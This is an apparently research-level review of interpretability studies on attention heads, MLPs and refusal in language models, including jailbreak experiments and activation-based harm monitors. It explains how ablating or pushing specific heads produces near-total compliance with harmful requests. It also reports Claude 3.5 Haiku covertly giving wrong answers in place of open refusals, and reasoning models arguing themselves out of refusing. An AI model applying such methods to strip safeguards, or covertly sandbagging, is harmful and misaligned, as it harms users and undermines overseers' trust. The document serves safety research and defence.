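If the refusal heads contribute 10 units on the harmful prompt and 2 on the neutral one, the gap is 8. A forward patch that lowers the 10 to 7.6 explains 30% of the gap, and a backward patch that raises the 2 to 7.2 explains 65%. These are close to the actual values for Llama-2-7b-chat.

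| Model | Forward: neutral output into the harmful run | Backward: harmful output into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

The swap only partly rules out a shared upstream cause, although Chu and colleagues conclude that it does so fully. If something early in the network drove both groups of heads and the detection heads had no influence on the refusal heads, swapping the detection heads' output would change nothing. It changed a good deal in five of the six models, so this explanation fails for those five. However, a shared cause can exist alongside a path through the detection heads, and the forward results suggest that it does. In the same five models, 65% to 80% of the gap remained after the swap. Something else must keep the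 refusal heads active, and other heads and MLPs can still process the harmful word in the prompt.

The backward effect is larger than the forward one in every model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern for parts that can substitute for each other, where inserting the signal is often enough but removing it from one route leaves the others intact. Llama-3 shows the pattern most strongly, which may mean it has more redundant routes than the other models. However, the gap between harmful and neutral prompts was also much smaller in Llama-3, which makes its percentages less reliable.

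Chu and colleagues don't report a random-head control for patching. Any head that brings information about the changed word to the last token will write something different in the two runs, so swapping thirty such heads could affect the refusal heads even if none of the thirty responded to harm. Patching the same number of other heads from the same layers would show how much of the 20 to 35% is specific to the detection heads. They could also swap outputs between two prompts that contain different harmless words. If the detection heads respond only to harm, this swap should have almost no effect on the refusal heads.

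### Harmless but difficult prompts

In a separate test of three models, Chu and colleagues measured how much each group of heads wrote along the refusal direction at the last prompt token for five types of prompt. The results bear on whether the heads respond to harm or to anything unusual. The ambiguous prompts are harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The difficult prompts are mathematics problems from GSM8K and questions from hard subjects in MMLU. Each cell gives the detection heads' signal, then the refusal heads' signal.

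| Prompts | Llama-2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
| Harmless but ambiguous | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| Difficult mathematics | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |
| Difficult questions | 0.014 / 0.119 | 0.009 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.066 |
| Easy | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |

Both signals are highest on harmful prompts in all three models and lowest on the two difficult sets, so the heads are not responding to difficulty. The detection heads' signal is also about three or four times as strong on harmful requests as on the OR-Bench prompts, which look harmful but are not. This makes it less likely that these heads respond only to alarming vocabulary, though OR-Bench prompts differ from the harmful ones in many ways besides intent.

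The refusal heads are less selective, especially in Llama-2. Their signal on easy harmless prompts is 63% of their signal on harmful ones in that model, and 27% in Qwen3. Most of what they write along the refusal direction in Llama-2 is therefore constant, and only about a third depends on the request. The test did not include Llama-3, the model in which patching found almost no path between the two groups.

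### Doubling what the heads write

If these heads support refusal, strengthening them should make a model harder to jailbreak. Chu and colleagues multiplied the output matrices of the top 3% of detection heads, the top 3% of refusal heads, or both, by 2. In some runs they also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They attacked the models with GCG, which optimises a string of tokens added to the request, and ADV-LLM, which uses a language model tuned to generate jailbreaks. They used Llama Guard to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the safety rate (the percentage of harmful requests that received a reply classified as safe) under GCG.

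| Change | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 72 | 40 | 6 | 27 | 53 |
| Detection heads | 68 | 97 | 79 | 8 | 52 | 91 |
| Refusal heads | 75 | 92 | 65 | 18 | 46 | 88 |
| Both | 87 | 99 | 86 | 30 | 56 | 93 |
| Both, plus neurons | 95 | 97 | 87 | 45 | 89 | 100 |

Strengthening either group raised the safety rate in every model, and strengthening both raised it further. Under ADV-LLM, which was harder to resist, doubling both groups of heads raised Llama-3's rate from 14% to 89%, but Qwen2.5's only from 3% to 12%. The workshop paper had reported 99% for Llama-3 under both attacks. Adding the neurons doesn't always help. In Llama-3, it lowered the rate under ADV-LLM back to 27% and the rate on plain harmful requests from 100% to 91%.

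The gain from refusal heads is unsurprising because the ranking selected heads that write along the refusal direction. The detection heads are more interesting because their score depends only on attention. In Llama-3, doubling them raised the safety rate by 25 points, yet swapping their output had explained only 0.7% of the refusal heads' gap in the harmful run. Most of the benefit in that model may reach the answer by a route other than the one measured, or doubling many heads in the early and middle layers may have a more general effect. Scaling an equal number of random heads from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper has no such control.

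Chu and colleagues next made the best setting for each model permanent and generated new GCG suffixes against the edited models. The average safety rate rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. This average matches the 83% that one of their tables gives for the edited Qwen3, but another table gives 89%. Against GCG prompts that were not re-optimised, the average over five runs rose from 46.5% to 89.5%, so an attacker who targets the edited model removes nearly two fifths of the gain. The effect is clearest in Mistral, which had a safety rate of 95.0% against the earlier prompts and 62% against the new ones.

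### The cost of strengthening

Chu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7 percentage points over four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, but the mean in their table is about 2.0 points. The loss varied widely between models. The edit had almost no effect on Guanaco's accuracy, but lowered Qwen2.5's from 79.2% to 71.6% on PIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday objects. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 58% in Llama-2 and 38% in Qwen2.5. The size of the rise in Llama-2 suggests that the edit disturbs its ordinary text prediction, although Chu and colleagues call the increases modest.

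Five of the six edited models also refused more harmless requests. On 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, and four other models' rates rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. Llama-2's rate fell from 69.4% to 64.2%. Chu and colleagues interpret the results as a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless requests. This is plausible for Llama-2, but part of the other five models' improved safety looks like a general increase in refusals. Chu and colleagues counted these refusals with a keyword list. If it is the list they used for their other checks, which includes "However" and "instead", some of the counted refusals are ordinary answers.

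Stronger scaling removed the benefit. Multiplying the top 3% of both groups by 4 instead of 2 dropped the safety rate under GCG to 8% or lower in all six models. The replies probably broke down and Llama Guard labelled the broken text unsafe, since amplifying safety heads seems unlikely to have made the models willing to help. Accuracy results support this explanation. Multiplying only the detection heads by 3, while keeping the refusal heads at 2, lowered Qwen3's MMLU score from 72.6% to 43.5%.

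A small human check supports this. One annotator labelled 100 replies without knowing which model had produced them, counting incoherent and off-topic text as safe. The annotator judged 94% of the replies from strengthened models safe, while Llama Guard judged 78% safe. For replies from the original models, the figures were 68% for the annotator and 63% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard evidently flags some replies from edited models that contain no usable harmful content.

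### Removing parts of the circuit under attack

The classifier's behaviour matters for the most dramatic result in Chu and colleagues, which comes from removing the highest-ranked components instead of strengthening them. Removing 1%, 3% and 5% of the components changed the safety rate (%) under GCG as follows.

| Share removed | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
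| None | 54 | 75 | 51 | 3 | 29 | 55 |
| 1% | 40 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| 3% | 32 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 5% | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The removed components include detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads, so the result is weak evidence about the role of heads alone. In Llama-3, the safety rate collapsed after 1% of the components were removed, although the detection heads had hardly any measurable influence on the refusal heads. The loss of the neurons or the refusal heads could explain the collapse, and so could general damage to the model.

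All the prompts carried adversarial suffixes, which succeeded between a quarter and nearly all of the time even before removal. The table shows that removal further weakens a model under attack, but not that the model would answer a plain harmful request, which is what Zhou and colleagues tested. Guanaco's row is uninformative because the model began at 3%. The experiment again lacks a control that removes random components. Llama Guard also seems to label some broken replies unsafe, so a rate near zero could reflect compliance or gibberish. Measuring refusals on plain requests after removing only the detection heads, or only the refusal heads, would have tested the account much more directly.

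### Late MLPs write more refusal than attention does

Results in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) make it doubtful that attention contributes most to producing a refusal, despite the name "refusal heads". (This Weng is not the one who worked with Chu and Sun.) The study compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions, and measured whole attention and MLP blocks rather than single heads.

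For each block, they converted the residual stream before and after the block into scores $z$ for every possible next token. They then computed how strongly each state favours a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens:

$$\mathrm{RES} = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c} .$$

The change in RES across a block is the amount of refusal the block writes. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful prompts leaves the part that depends on harm. For example, if a block raises RES from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from 1 to 2 on harmless ones, the harm-dependent part is 3 − 1 = 2. The subtraction removes the constant part, which made up most of the refusal heads' signal in Llama-2.

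In all 18 chat models, the MLPs wrote more harm-dependent refusal than attention did. The strongest MLP contributions came near the end of the network. Attention blocks wrote slightly more against refusal than towards it, by a ratio of 1.20 to 1 after post-training (the phase that turns a base model into a chat model). Individual refusal heads can still exist if other heads cancel them, but the result makes it less likely that heads are the main source of the refusal signal, at least at the start of the answer, where Weng and colleagues measured it.

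In all 36 models, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts more accurately from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, with the largest difference in early layers. The two kinds of prompt were already distinguishable in base models, and post-training didn't systematically make them easier to tell apart. Post-training did increase the amount of refusal written by MLPs in all 18 pairs, and the amount written by attention in 12 of them. This helps explain an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, whose chat model refused almost as reliably after they replaced its attention weights with those of the base model.

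Weng and colleagues also patched early attention outputs, which shifted the refusal score at the end of the network. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their normal values removed much of this shift, far more than restoring later attention outputs did. The path from detection to refusal therefore seems to run largely through MLPs. This agrees with Chu and colleagues, who found that removing safety neurons weakens the refusal heads more than removing detection heads does. RES applies the model's final output step to intermediate states, so it may misrepresent what early layers contribute.

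### An early gate head and later amplifiers

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, proposes a more specific arrangement in which one early head (the gate) triggers a group of later heads (the amplifiers) that strengthen the refusal signal. He studied Qwen3-8B on questions about Chinese politics that the model may refuse or evade, and Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B mostly on harmful requests. Each sensitive prompt has a control with the same structure. For example, the control for a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 is a question about the Berlin Wall in 1989.

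The gate in Qwen3-8B is head 17-17. It attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts, and to punctuation on the controls. It would therefore probably qualify as a detection head under Chu and colleagues' score. The amplifiers, in layers 22 and 23, attend mostly to formatting tokens, which fits the finding that refusal appears at the template tokens after the instruction.

The gate, head 17-17, ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by how much it directly raises refusal tokens, and it contributed less than 1% of the total, so a ranking by direct contribution would have missed it. Frank found it through a series of narrower tests. He first reduced the sensitive-content direction in each candidate head and kept the ten heads with the largest effect. For each of these, he swapped the head's output between the sensitive prompt and its control. He measured the probability of the answer that the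 model gives to the control, which drops when the prompt is sensitive. If a head matters, swapping its output should reverse part of this drop on the sensitive prompt and cause part of it on the control.

| Model | Gate | Control output into the sensitive run | Sensitive output into the control run | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17-17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
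| Phi-4-mini | 13-7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13-2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The middle columns give the share of the drop that one head accounts for. In Qwen3-8B this share is tiny, though a permutation test found it very unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.0001). These figures measure one head's effect on a whole answer, so they aren't directly comparable to the much larger 20 to 35% that Chu and colleagues found for a group of heads' effect on the activity of other heads.

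For the last column, Frank zeroed the gate and found that most later heads then wrote less towards refusal. In a control on 20 prompt pairs in Qwen3-8B, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with an average of 3.9% and a maximum of 7.7% for ten random heads at similar depth. Unlike the control for Chu and colleagues' detection heads, this one takes depth into account. The later heads depend only partly on the gate, though. In Phi-4-mini, head 16-13, which Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier, wrote more towards refusal after he removed the gate.

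Frank also had people who didn't know which heads he had disabled label replies from Phi-4-mini as refusals or not. The intact model refused 33 of 33 harmful requests. It refused 32 with the gate head disabled and 30 with five heads of the gate's layer disabled. Disabling ten heads spread over several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. The gate therefore influences later heads but doesn't control whether this model refuses. Patching can reveal that later heads depend on a particular head even when the model has enough redundancy to refuse without it. The ten-head result is hard to interpret fully, since the labels don't distinguish harmful answers from garbled ones and there is no behavioural control with ten random heads disabled.

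### Harm and refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a different relation between harm, refusal and attention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The model gave wrong answers rather than refusing openly. A model that deliberately avoided every correct answer would score close to zero.

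Features are directions in activation space that a separately trained dictionary extracts and that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The model's feature for "correct answer" was still stronger on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which option was right. Certain heads normally attend to that option and carry it to the position where the model writes its answer. Under the harmful statement, these heads often attended to the wrong option.

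The reason lies in the attention scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one at the token that asks and one at the token it looks at:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} q_a\, k_b\, I_{ab},$$

where $q_a$ and $k_b$ are the strengths of the two features and $I_{ab}$ is how strongly the head links them. Two pairs mattered here. "Need an answer" on the query side and "correct answer" on the key side raise the score. A feature active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", lowers the score when it meets a harm feature on the key side. This second interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had no notable interaction with "correct answer" itself.

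Suppose the right option gets +3 from the first pair and −3.5 from the second, for a total of −0.5, while the wrong option gets +1 and −1, for a total of 0. The head then attends slightly more to the wrong option. If the refusal feature is off, the second pair contributes nothing to either option, and the head attends more to the right one, which scores 3 against 1. If the harm feature is instead stronger on the wrong option, making that option's second term −2.5, the right option scores higher, at −0.5 against −1.5.

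Goel and colleagues restored accuracy to 93% by suppressing the refusal feature, and got the same result by suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the right option did not reliably help. They suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features, while a single feature accounts for much of the refusal.

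In Chu and colleagues' account, detection heads attend more to a harmful word and then pass a signal to refusal heads. The order is different in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the refusal feature is already active before the heads that choose among answer options compute their attention. Together with the harm features, it turns those heads away from the answer. Choosing among options is an ordinary function, so these heads would not appear on a list of safety heads. Ablating them would presumably damage the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions without restoring the correct answers.

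Goel and colleagues present their work as preliminary, and it concerns wrong answers rather than open refusals. They also found signs of a similar mechanism when users ask for a diagnosis of medical symptoms or for help with a fake invoice. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statement, so the effect depends on post-training. It is unclear whether post-training created the mechanism or extended something the base model already had.

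## Heads that jailbreak prompts suppress and heads they leave active

A successful jailbreak prompt stops a model from refusing without changing its heads, so researchers can compare the same heads when refusal works and when it fails. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, made this comparison in Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, lost much of their activity when the jailbreak succeeded, while others in the middle layers became more active. Yin and colleagues call the first group adversarially compromised heads (more simply, suppressed heads) and the second safety-aligned heads (more simply, robust heads).

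### Tracing the refusal direction back to early layers

Yin and colleagues began with each model's refusal direction, at layer 14 in Llama-2 and layer 12 in Llama-3. The projection score of Huang and colleagues misses early heads that act only through later ones, so Yin and colleagues carried the direction backwards through the heads' output and value matrices. With vectors as columns,

$$u_h^{(l)} = \big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} u_h^{(l)} .$$

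Here $r^{(l)}$ is the direction for layer $l$, and $u_h^{(l)}$ is its counterpart inside head $h$. The head's score on a prompt is $o_h \cdot u_h^{(l)}$, where $o_h$ is the head's result at the end of the prompt, before the output matrix is applied.

The published algorithm omits a head's direct effect on the middle layers, which matters most for early heads. A head's output stays in the residual stream, so it reaches the middle layers directly as well as through other heads. A full calculation would add $r^{(l)}$ itself to the sum that defines $r^{(l-1)}$. Without this term, the score of a head in layer 0 counts only influence that passes through another head in every layer on the way. The algorithm also leaves out how much the later heads attend to the token in question and, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the MLPs. The scores are therefore a rough guide to an early head's influence,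 and the interventions are better evidence.

### How the heads fall into groups

The harmful requests came from four public datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca. From about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, Yin and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

They then compared the distributions of a head's scores on different prompts, using the overlap coefficient

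$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx ,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. For two bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 0.5 means that the averages lie about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

Yin and colleagues counted a head as relevant to harm if its scores on refused harmful requests and on harmless ones overlapped by less than 0.5. They then measured how much each head's scores on the refused requests overlapped with its scores on successful jailbreak versions of those requests. Heads with an overlap above 0.5 formed a stable group, which they call harmful-salient heads. Heads with an overlap below 0.5 counted as suppressed if their average score fell under the jailbreak and as robust if it rose. The abstract describes the robust heads as maintaining their activity, but the rule requires an increase in average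 score.

The rule checks whether a score rose or fell but not whether the head's response to harm became stronger. The following made-up heads show the problem. Scores are in standard deviations from the harmless average, and the distributions are narrow enough to pass the overlap tests.

| Refused request | Successful jailbreak | Group | Response to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | −0.5 | suppressed | lost |
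| +2.0 | +3.5 | robust | stronger |
| +2.0 | +1.9 | stable | unchanged |
| −2.0 | −0.2 | robust | mostly lost |

The last head normally writes against refusal on harmful requests and nearly stops doing so under the jailbreak. It counts as robust even though it no longer distinguishes the harmful request from a harmless one. Yin and colleagues don't report how many heads behave this way.

| Model | Pairs | Layers analysed | Heads analysed | Stable | Suppressed | Robust |
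|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 378 | 0–14 | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 176 | 0–12 | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 40 | 0–26 | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, over 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the robust heads are mainly in layers 5 to 12. The 70-billion-parameter model shows the same ordering, but Yin and colleagues treat that result as a preliminary check because so few jailbreaks succeeded against it. The group sizes depend heavily on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads in Llama-3-8B from 7 to 45, so a count such as "21 heads" reflects the chosen cutoff more than a natural boundary.

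### Pushing the suppressed heads against refusal

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues changed their outputs on plain harmful requests. They subtracted the vector $0.8\,u_h^{(l)}$ from each head's output at the end of the prompt, whatever the head had computed. They call this ablation, although it doesn't set outputs to zero. It makes a head write against refusal, which is stronger than silencing it. They added heads to the intervention in order, starting from layer 0, and compared the attack success rate with that for random heads over ten draws.

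| Model | No change | 8 suppressed heads | All suppressed heads | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | about 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% ± 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | about 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% ± 3.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | about 6% | about 7% | about 98% | not reported |

Llama-3-70B needed about 40 of its 5,120 heads to reach the level that Llama-3-8B reached with 8 of its 1,024. In both models, that is about 0.78% of the heads.

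The gap between suppressed and random heads is large enough to rule out that pushing any twenty heads would have the same effect. But Yin and colleagues don't report matching the random heads by layer. The first eight suppressed heads are all in layers 0 to 3, where damage is most disruptive, and a random draw would contain few heads that early. Twenty random heads from the first four layers would be a much stronger control.

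Yin and colleagues argue that the altered models are not generally damaged because their replies stay coherent and on topic. They show four example requests and leave capability benchmarks to future work. But in one of their examples, Llama-3 with four altered heads was asked how to evade a laboratory's screening system and offered a guide to using it. The model seems to have misread the request, which weakens their argument. A judge that checks only whether refusal phrases are absent would count this reply as compliance, and Yin and colleagues don't name the judge behind their rates.

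### What the robust heads contribute

For the robust heads, Yin and colleagues applied the same subtraction on jailbreak prompts and measured the average absolute activity of heads in later layers, up to layer 25.

| Model | Refused request | Successful jailbreak | Jailbreak, robust heads altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |

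Altering the robust heads lowered the activity by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. Yin and colleagues conclude that these heads are an important source of the signal that survives a jailbreak. The figures support a more modest claim, because more than four fifths of the activity remained. The test also had no random-head control, and it averaged absolute values, which counts heads that write against refusal as well as those that write towards it. The jailbreak itself reduced activity more, by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3, so the signal persists but is weaker.

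It is also unclear what the robust heads respond to. Yin and colleagues divided each head's score between the words of the original request and the text that the jailbreak added. The original request contributed about equally to suppressed and robust heads, with medians within ±0.15 standard deviations, while the added text contributed about −1.5 in suppressed heads and +1.5 in robust ones. The extra activity of the robust heads therefore comes from the added text. They may respond to anything that looks manipulative, and placing the same text around harmless requests would test this. The stable heads, which outnumber the robust ones by more than two to one in both smaller models, are better candidates for a lasting response to the harm itself.

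### Between detection and refusal

If the finding holds, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, so the failure lies between detection and refusal. Strengthening the connection from recognition to refusal might fix such a model, but improving recognition alone would not. *HARC* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis and proposes training harm recognition and refusal to work together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions diverge most in late layers, which would allow certain jailbreaks to suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

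Earlier work linked refusal more closely to the recognition of harm. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that most existing attacks remove a "refusal feature" that often also predicts whether a request is harmful. If the model used this single feature both to refuse and to recognize harm, removing it would remove the recognition of harm as well.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* directly tests whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so the refusal-like word was the correct answer for harmless requests. Pushing activations along the harm direction changed the answer on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction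 generally left it at "No". They also computed a harm score, which measures how close a prompt's activations are to those of typical harmful requests. Under some jailbreaks, the harm score stayed high although the refusal score had turned negative. The harm score also barely changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

Persuasion prompts were an exception because they sometimes turned the harm score negative too. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) likewise reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harm. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that jailbroken models still recognise harm. Whether they do seems to depend on the kind of jailbreak, and perhaps on the model.

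Deng and colleagues used the same harm question to study the heads they had identified as supporting refusal. Setting these heads to zero reduced the share of AdvBench requests that Llama-2-7b-chat labelled harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, while the share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 97.1%. So losing such heads can weaken harm detection in Llama-2, whereas in Qwen2.5 they seem to act mainly on the refusal.

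The suppressed heads come earlier in the network than the robust ones, so they can't be a later step that fails after the robust heads have detected harm. This order would fit better if the two groups worked in parallel. Refusal might need a signal from the early heads, while the robust heads in the middle layers respond to something in the request that isn't enough to cause a refusal alone. Yin and colleagues leave the connections between the two groups to future work.

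### Reading the remaining signal

If a signal survives the jailbreak, a monitor could read it before the model answers. Yin and colleagues built a detector that projects component outputs onto the refusal direction, keeps the components that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and averages the highest scores. It doesn't require training model weights, but it uses labelled prompts to choose components and set thresholds.

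For Llama-3-8B, the detector averaged the top 875 of 1,055 components, a pool larger than the model's 1,024 heads, so it doesn't rely on the 17 robust heads in particular. Its success shows that much of the network carries usable information, but it provides little evidence about those 17 heads.

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, first for the model's own refusals and then for the detector. The first three sets contain adversarial prompts.

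| Model | HarmBench-Adversarial | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | All ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.832 → 0.797 | 0.581 → 0.649 | 0.885 → 0.880 | 0.664 → 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.864 → 0.891 | 0.887 → 0.964 | 0.888 → 0.943 | 0.797 → 0.888 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.565 → 0.901 | 0.437 → 0.985 | 0.483 → 0.907 | 0.506 → 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.737 → 0.916 | 0.270 → 0.976 | 0.515 → 0.886 | 0.470 → 0.853 |

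Llama-3's 0.888 is slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. The gains are largest in Qwen and Gemma, whose head groups Yin and colleagues did not map. In Llama-2, which they did map, the detector was slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three adversarial sets. The detector also produces many false alarms. The Llama-3 version let through only 41.8% of difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench, though the model itself let through even fewer, 32.9%.

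*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a similar monitor, Latent Guard, based on the harm score. It flagged 100% of successful jailbreaks that used prompt templates in both Llama models and 53.5% in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It flagged 41.6% of successful persuasion prompts in Llama-2, 65.0% in Llama-3 and 75.0% in Qwen2. Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 17.8% of those prompts.

### Why a drop in activity is not yet a cause

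Huang and colleagues had also found weaker head activity under jailbreaks. They summed the projection scores of the eight highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, for the original harmful prompt and for several jailbreak versions of it. The total was considerably lower under every jailbreak, and results were similar in three other models. Under one attack, however, head 12-1 lost almost all of its score while head 16-15's score rose.

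Part of this drop may come from how Yin and colleagues chose the heads. The eight heads with the highest scores on one prompt will tend to score lower on almost any other prompt, because some of them ranked highly for reasons specific to the first. Testing a harmless rewording of the request would show how large this effect is. Failed jailbreak prompts would be an even better comparison, because if the scores fell just as much when the model still refused, the drop could not explain compliance. The researchers discarded thousands of attempts that could have served as this control.

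Even if the heads' activity dropped only in successful jailbreaks, the drop could be a side effect, because the jailbreak text might cause compliance through other parts of the model while also lowering the heads' activity. Continuation heads, which Deng and colleagues found work against refusal, could be one such part. Under their jailbreak prompts, Llama-2 answered 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the output of one continuation head by five raised this to 53.9%, without directly changing the heads that support refusal. Amplifying three refusal-supporting heads by the same factor lowered it to 4.4%.

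They also steered the model using the contrast between a run with amplified refusal-supporting heads and one with amplified continuation heads. This cut the attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%, while the same procedure with random heads lowered it only to 53%. Compliance under these prompts therefore depends on the balance between the two groups, so measuring only the refusal-supporting heads would not fully explain it.

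Yin and colleagues' intervention goes further than Huang and colleagues' comparison by showing that pushing the suppressed heads against refusal is enough to produce compliance. It doesn't show that jailbreaks work this way, and Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks use only this route. The missing reverse experiment is to run a successful jailbreak prompt while restoring the suppressed heads' outputs from the refused request. If this brought refusal back and restoring other heads from the same layers did not, the suppression would be necessary for that jailbreak's success.

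## Reasoning models: heads that support refusal and heads that weaken it

Reasoning models can lose a refusal without any jailbreak prompt. They write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before they answer, and the refusal signal has to last from the prompt through that text to the first word of the answer. At every token, attention heads can carry the signal forward or weaken it. Methods that score heads by the first token of the reply work badly for these models. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the models they sampled nearly always began their replies with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused.

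Reasoning can also undo a refusal. Yong and Bach (2026) report in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models given harmless training in mathematics or code produce reasoning that justifies answering harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user has a good purpose. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise reports that writing a chain of thought suppresses a model's existing safety abilities.

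A reasoning model's decision to refuse depends partly on the reasoning it has written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was kept, 70% when it was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the steering. An ablation that stays on while a model reasons can therefore change both the activations and the text that the model reads before it answers.

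### A refusal score for every token

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, released in October 2025, tracks refusal through the reasoning of a range of models with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe takes the residual-stream vector $h_j$ at token $j$ and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma\big(W^{\top} h_j + b\big).$$

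The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The researchers trained the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ on 256 examples, each made up of a prompt, the model's reasoning and the marker that closes the reasoning. The probe read the last layer at the final token. The refusals came from AdvBench, and the non-refusals were ordinary answers to harmless prompts. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

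They then applied it to every token. In models with poor safety scores, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family, and dropped sharply in the last few tokens, where the model ends its reasoning and moves to the answer. The drop was larger in deeper layers and small or absent in safer models. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. They conclude that these models intend to refuse while they reason and that something suppresses the intention at the end.

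The probe could as easily have learned to recognise harmful subjects as upcoming refusals, because every refusal in its training data answers a harmful request and every ordinary answer follows a harmless one. A plateau might then show only that the model still represents the request as harmful. The low score at the end is less surprising, since the probe learned from that position and a model about to comply should score low there.

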